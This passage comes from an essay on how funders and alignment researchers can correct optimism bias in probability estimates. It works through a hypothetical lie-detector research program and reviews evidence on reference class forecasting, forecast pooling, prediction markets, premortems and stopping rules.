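The right discount depends on what inflated the odds. Suppose researchers elsewhere give the lie detector a 20% chance on average. Dana wrote down 32% before she joined the program. A year later she gives 45% in an anonymous survey and 60% in a talk to recruits. Of the 40 points between her public figure and the outsiders' average, 12 were there before she joined, 13 appeared afterwards, and 15 appear only in public.

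The last 15 points are the easiest to interpret, because she doesn't claim to believe them in private. The middle 13 could come from wishful thinking or from what she learned on the job. To find out which, someone could show the year's results to outsiders. If the results explain her rise from 32% to 45%, which multiplies her odds by about 1.7, they should also move an outsider from 20% to about 30%. If a dozen competent outsiders stay near 20%, the results probably don't explain her rise.

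The first 12 points could reflect good judgment or the optimizer's curse. Records from many newcomers would help show which. If newcomers overrated the agendas they joined but learned from the results without bias, their estimates should fall on average after they joined. If their estimates rose while few of the programs succeeded, something that happened after they joined would have to explain the rise.

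Former members can provide another comparison if the group recorded their estimates before they left. If those estimates were always low, the departures explain some of the group's optimism. If the estimates fell only after they left, membership may have kept them high. But people who leave want to feel they made the right decision, so their later estimates may be too low.

Researchers could also rate every agenda in the field. Someone who gives all of them high odds is either optimistic about the problem in general or tends to give high percentages. If a researcher gives high odds only to her own agenda, that fits both the optimizer's curse and wishful thinking. Having her ratings from before she joined as well would help distinguish the two.

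Randomly assigning researchers to agendas would separate the optimism that leads them to choose an agenda from the optimism they develop afterwards. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, which randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion shortly before the debate, so nobody picks a side because they believe in it. The debaters still came to hold factual beliefs that suited their side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing both sides and when the payment for accurate answers was increased tenfold.

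Pitching a program could therefore change what Dana believes, and an anonymous survey wouldn't detect that. She might benefit from believing her own pitch. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a blog post about this research, describes an earlier experiment in which raising people's confidence in their performance made them more persuasive.

Debaters spend very little time on each motion, so the experiment can't show how much a researcher's beliefs would change over several years. A fellowship for new alignment researchers could run a closer test. It could take applicants who would be happy with either of two agendas, assign each one an agenda at random, and ask all of them about both agendas a year later.

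### Correcting forecasts with past results

In 2003 the UK government began requiring planners of large projects to use reference class forecasting, a formal version of the outside view that adjusts an estimate based on how similar projects turned out. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. She studied 39 British transport projects from after the change, and 62% finished within a budget meant to be enough half the time. In the United States, which didn't use the method, only 53% of 68 projects finished within a budget meant to be enough 70% of the time.

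The 38% comes from an older study of 50 public projects of various kinds, so some of the improvement may reflect a different mix of projects. Park's data also leave out canceled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. The method mainly corrected the average. Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so a planner could not have relied on the forecast for a single project.

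A known discount can also encourage exaggeration, which is one of the objections Park discusses. If a funder halves every figure, an applicant who believes her odds are 20% has a reason to write 40%, and one who honestly writes 20% is treated as if she had written 10%. Bent Flyvbjerg, who introduced the method to urban planning, expected it to do little good where planners deliberately misstate their costs. Kahneman told Park that it should still work if an independent body runs the check, because the forecast then comes from past results rather than the planner. Park's results fit Kahneman's view better, but they don't show how much of the original error was deliberate.

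*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles on the method. It describes several studies in which the method beat conventional forecasts. It also describes a study from Iceland that found no clear reason to adopt the method, perhaps because planners there were already fairly accurate, and critics who blame overruns more on complexity and honest error than on bias.

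An accurate forecast doesn't make a project well run. Britain's high-speed railway HS2 had a reference class forecast before the government committed to building it. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable* argues that the maths did not fail. It attributes the trouble partly to unclear goals, shifting priorities and too little preparation.

Alignment funders could copy this method for schedules and budgets, though they would have far less data. The latest research on the British adjustments added data from more than 6,500 projects, according to the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*.

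### Pooling, training and betting

Combining many people's forecasts helps when their errors differ. Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments on social policies for *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*. When comparing two policies, 65% of individual experts picked the one that worked better. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time, and averaging ten experts was enough for most of the improvement.

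Averaging estimates doesn't remove errors that people share. Suppose ten members of Dana's team all overestimate the detector's chances by 15 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging cuts the independent error to about 3 points but doesn't reduce the shared 15-point error, so the team's average would look precise and still be far too high.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists to forecast the results of trials in their own specialty (*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*). Pooling the forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25, but an algorithm that used only base rates scored 0.19. Even the pooled forecasts didn't distinguish successful trials from unsuccessful ones. However, the overview by Kimmelman and colleagues found that experts'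 forecasts often contain a signal, especially when pooled.

In one experiment, brief training did not clearly improve individual forecasts. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, randomly assigned 148 cancer experts to a short training module or to no training. Experts in the training group forecast the results of five recently completed trials and then learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then made a total of 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials that were still running. The trained group had a Brier score of 0.21 and the untrained group 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

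An expert can't learn much about her calibration from five trials. If she gives each a 60% chance, she expects three successes. Even if her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, she will see two or fewer about a third of the time, so she can't tell bad luck from overconfidence. The experts also had little room to improve, because both groups were already well calibrated. Their Brier scores were better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, and they could tell positive trials from others fairly well, which Doussau and colleagues had not expected. People forecasting their own trials are much further off, so they might gain more from training.

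More detailed feedback doesn't necessarily help either. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, reviewers who got reports on their own scoring agreed with each other no better than reviewers who got a general report. Since everyone received some feedback, the trial can't show whether feedback is better than none.

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to be accurate. The economist Robin Hanson first suggested them for scientific claims, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a published finding replicated. The markets correctly predicted the outcomes for 73% of 103 findings, compared with 66% for the same researchers' average survey answers. Always predicting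 failure would have been correct about half the time.

The markets were still too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did. The survey average was 61%, so trading for money did more to separate good findings from bad than to reduce optimism. Prices and survey answers had a correlation of 0.85. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* found a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that a funder can get most of the information in market prices from a simple questionnaire.

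Bets on replications settle within months or a few years. A contract on whether the lie detector will work on superhuman models might tie up traders' money for a decade, and anyone who bet on a catastrophe could not expect to collect. Funders would do better with a market on whether the detector will pass an outside test by next December.

### Looking for failure before it happens

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. Dana's team might imagine that it is 2031 and the detector is useless. Collins writes in *The premortem* that the academic evidence for the method is thin. Its best-known statistic, that it makes people 30% better at identifying the right reasons for an outcome, misstates a 1989 study. The study found only that people listed about 30% more reasons, and it didn't check whether the reasons were any good.

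Premortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, seem to reduce confidence. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010) in which 178 students judged a plan for handling a flu outbreak. A premortem cut their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. But when the students then thought of solutions, the premortem group's confidence also rose the most. In an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), teams drawn from 101 program managers and engineers found more plausible and creative risks with a premortem than by brainstorming. *Improving Planning* found no significant difference between the number of reasons people gave in a premortem and when imagining the worst case, though the kinds of reasons differed.

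*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a side effect of the method. In four studies, a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball results or set themselves health goals, among other tasks. Premortems reduced participants' overconfidence but made them more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Participants were no more likely to try to improve their results. Dana's team might likewise write that companies refused access to their models and never consider that its own method was unsound. A leader could prevent some of this by asking for at least two causes that the team controls.

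A stopping rule set in advance can make later results more informative. Suppose a method that will eventually work has a 90% chance of passing Dana's next test, and one that won't has a 40% chance. If she agreed to stop after one failure, a pass should raise the funder's estimate that the method will work from 20% to 36%. But if she allows herself three independent attempts and reports only that the method passed, the estimate should rise only to 24%, because a method that won't work has a 78% chance of passing at least once.

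A strict rule that ends a program after one failure would end a tenth of the programs that would have worked. Dana could allow two attempts, as long as she decides this beforehand, names someone else to judge the results and reports both attempts.

A funder could also pay someone to look for flaws. Suppose a critic finds a serious flaw in 80% of programs that will fail and in 30% of programs that will work. If the critic finds one in Dana's program, the funder's estimate should fall from 20% to 9%, and if the critic finds none, it should rise to 47%. A critic who finds a fatal flaw in every program is as uninformative as a leader who is always confident. Paying per flaw would encourage this, so the funder should pay the critic for time spent or for accurate forecasts.

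The debating experiment suggests that a paid critic will come to believe the criticism, just as Dana may come to believe her pitch. The funder should therefore use the critic's arguments but get its final estimate from someone who has not had to argue either side. These benefits were calculated from invented numbers, whereas researchers have measured at least some effects of premortems, pooling and markets.

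### What to put in a public estimate

Most of these corrections require a clear figure from the group. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock says that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. He adds that high-status forecasters have little to gain from giving numbers, because they risk losing status if they are wrong. Funders could change this by asking every applicant for a numerical probability.

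A useful estimate from Dana might read: "As of October 2026, I think there is a 12% chance that by the end of 2030 our detector will catch nine in ten planted lies in a model that outperforms its overseers, as judged by an outside laboratory. This assumes we get access to the model's internals, which I think is 70% likely. I lowered my estimate from 20% in 2024 to 15% in 2025 and to 12% now, each time after failed tests."

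Other people can score the forecast later because it names an event and a deadline, which nobody can do with Leike's 85%. The condition matters because a listener could easily mistake 12% for the overall chance. If the detector can't work without access to the model's internals, the overall chance is 70% of 12%, or about 8%.

Readers can tell from the date which results Dana had seen when she made her estimate. If a rival publishes a strong result in November, they shouldn't assume that her October figure takes it into account.

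Dana's earlier estimates show how she responds to bad news, and they also allow a test for bias before 2030. If she says 12% today but expects to say 20% next year, she should say 20% now, because she already believes the evidence will justify it. One researcher's estimate may rise for years because the work is going well, but across many programs, rises and falls should roughly balance. If nearly every group's figure keeps going up, the earlier figures were too low or the later ones are too high. The eventual success rate would show which, provided the groups that gave up had published their estimates too.
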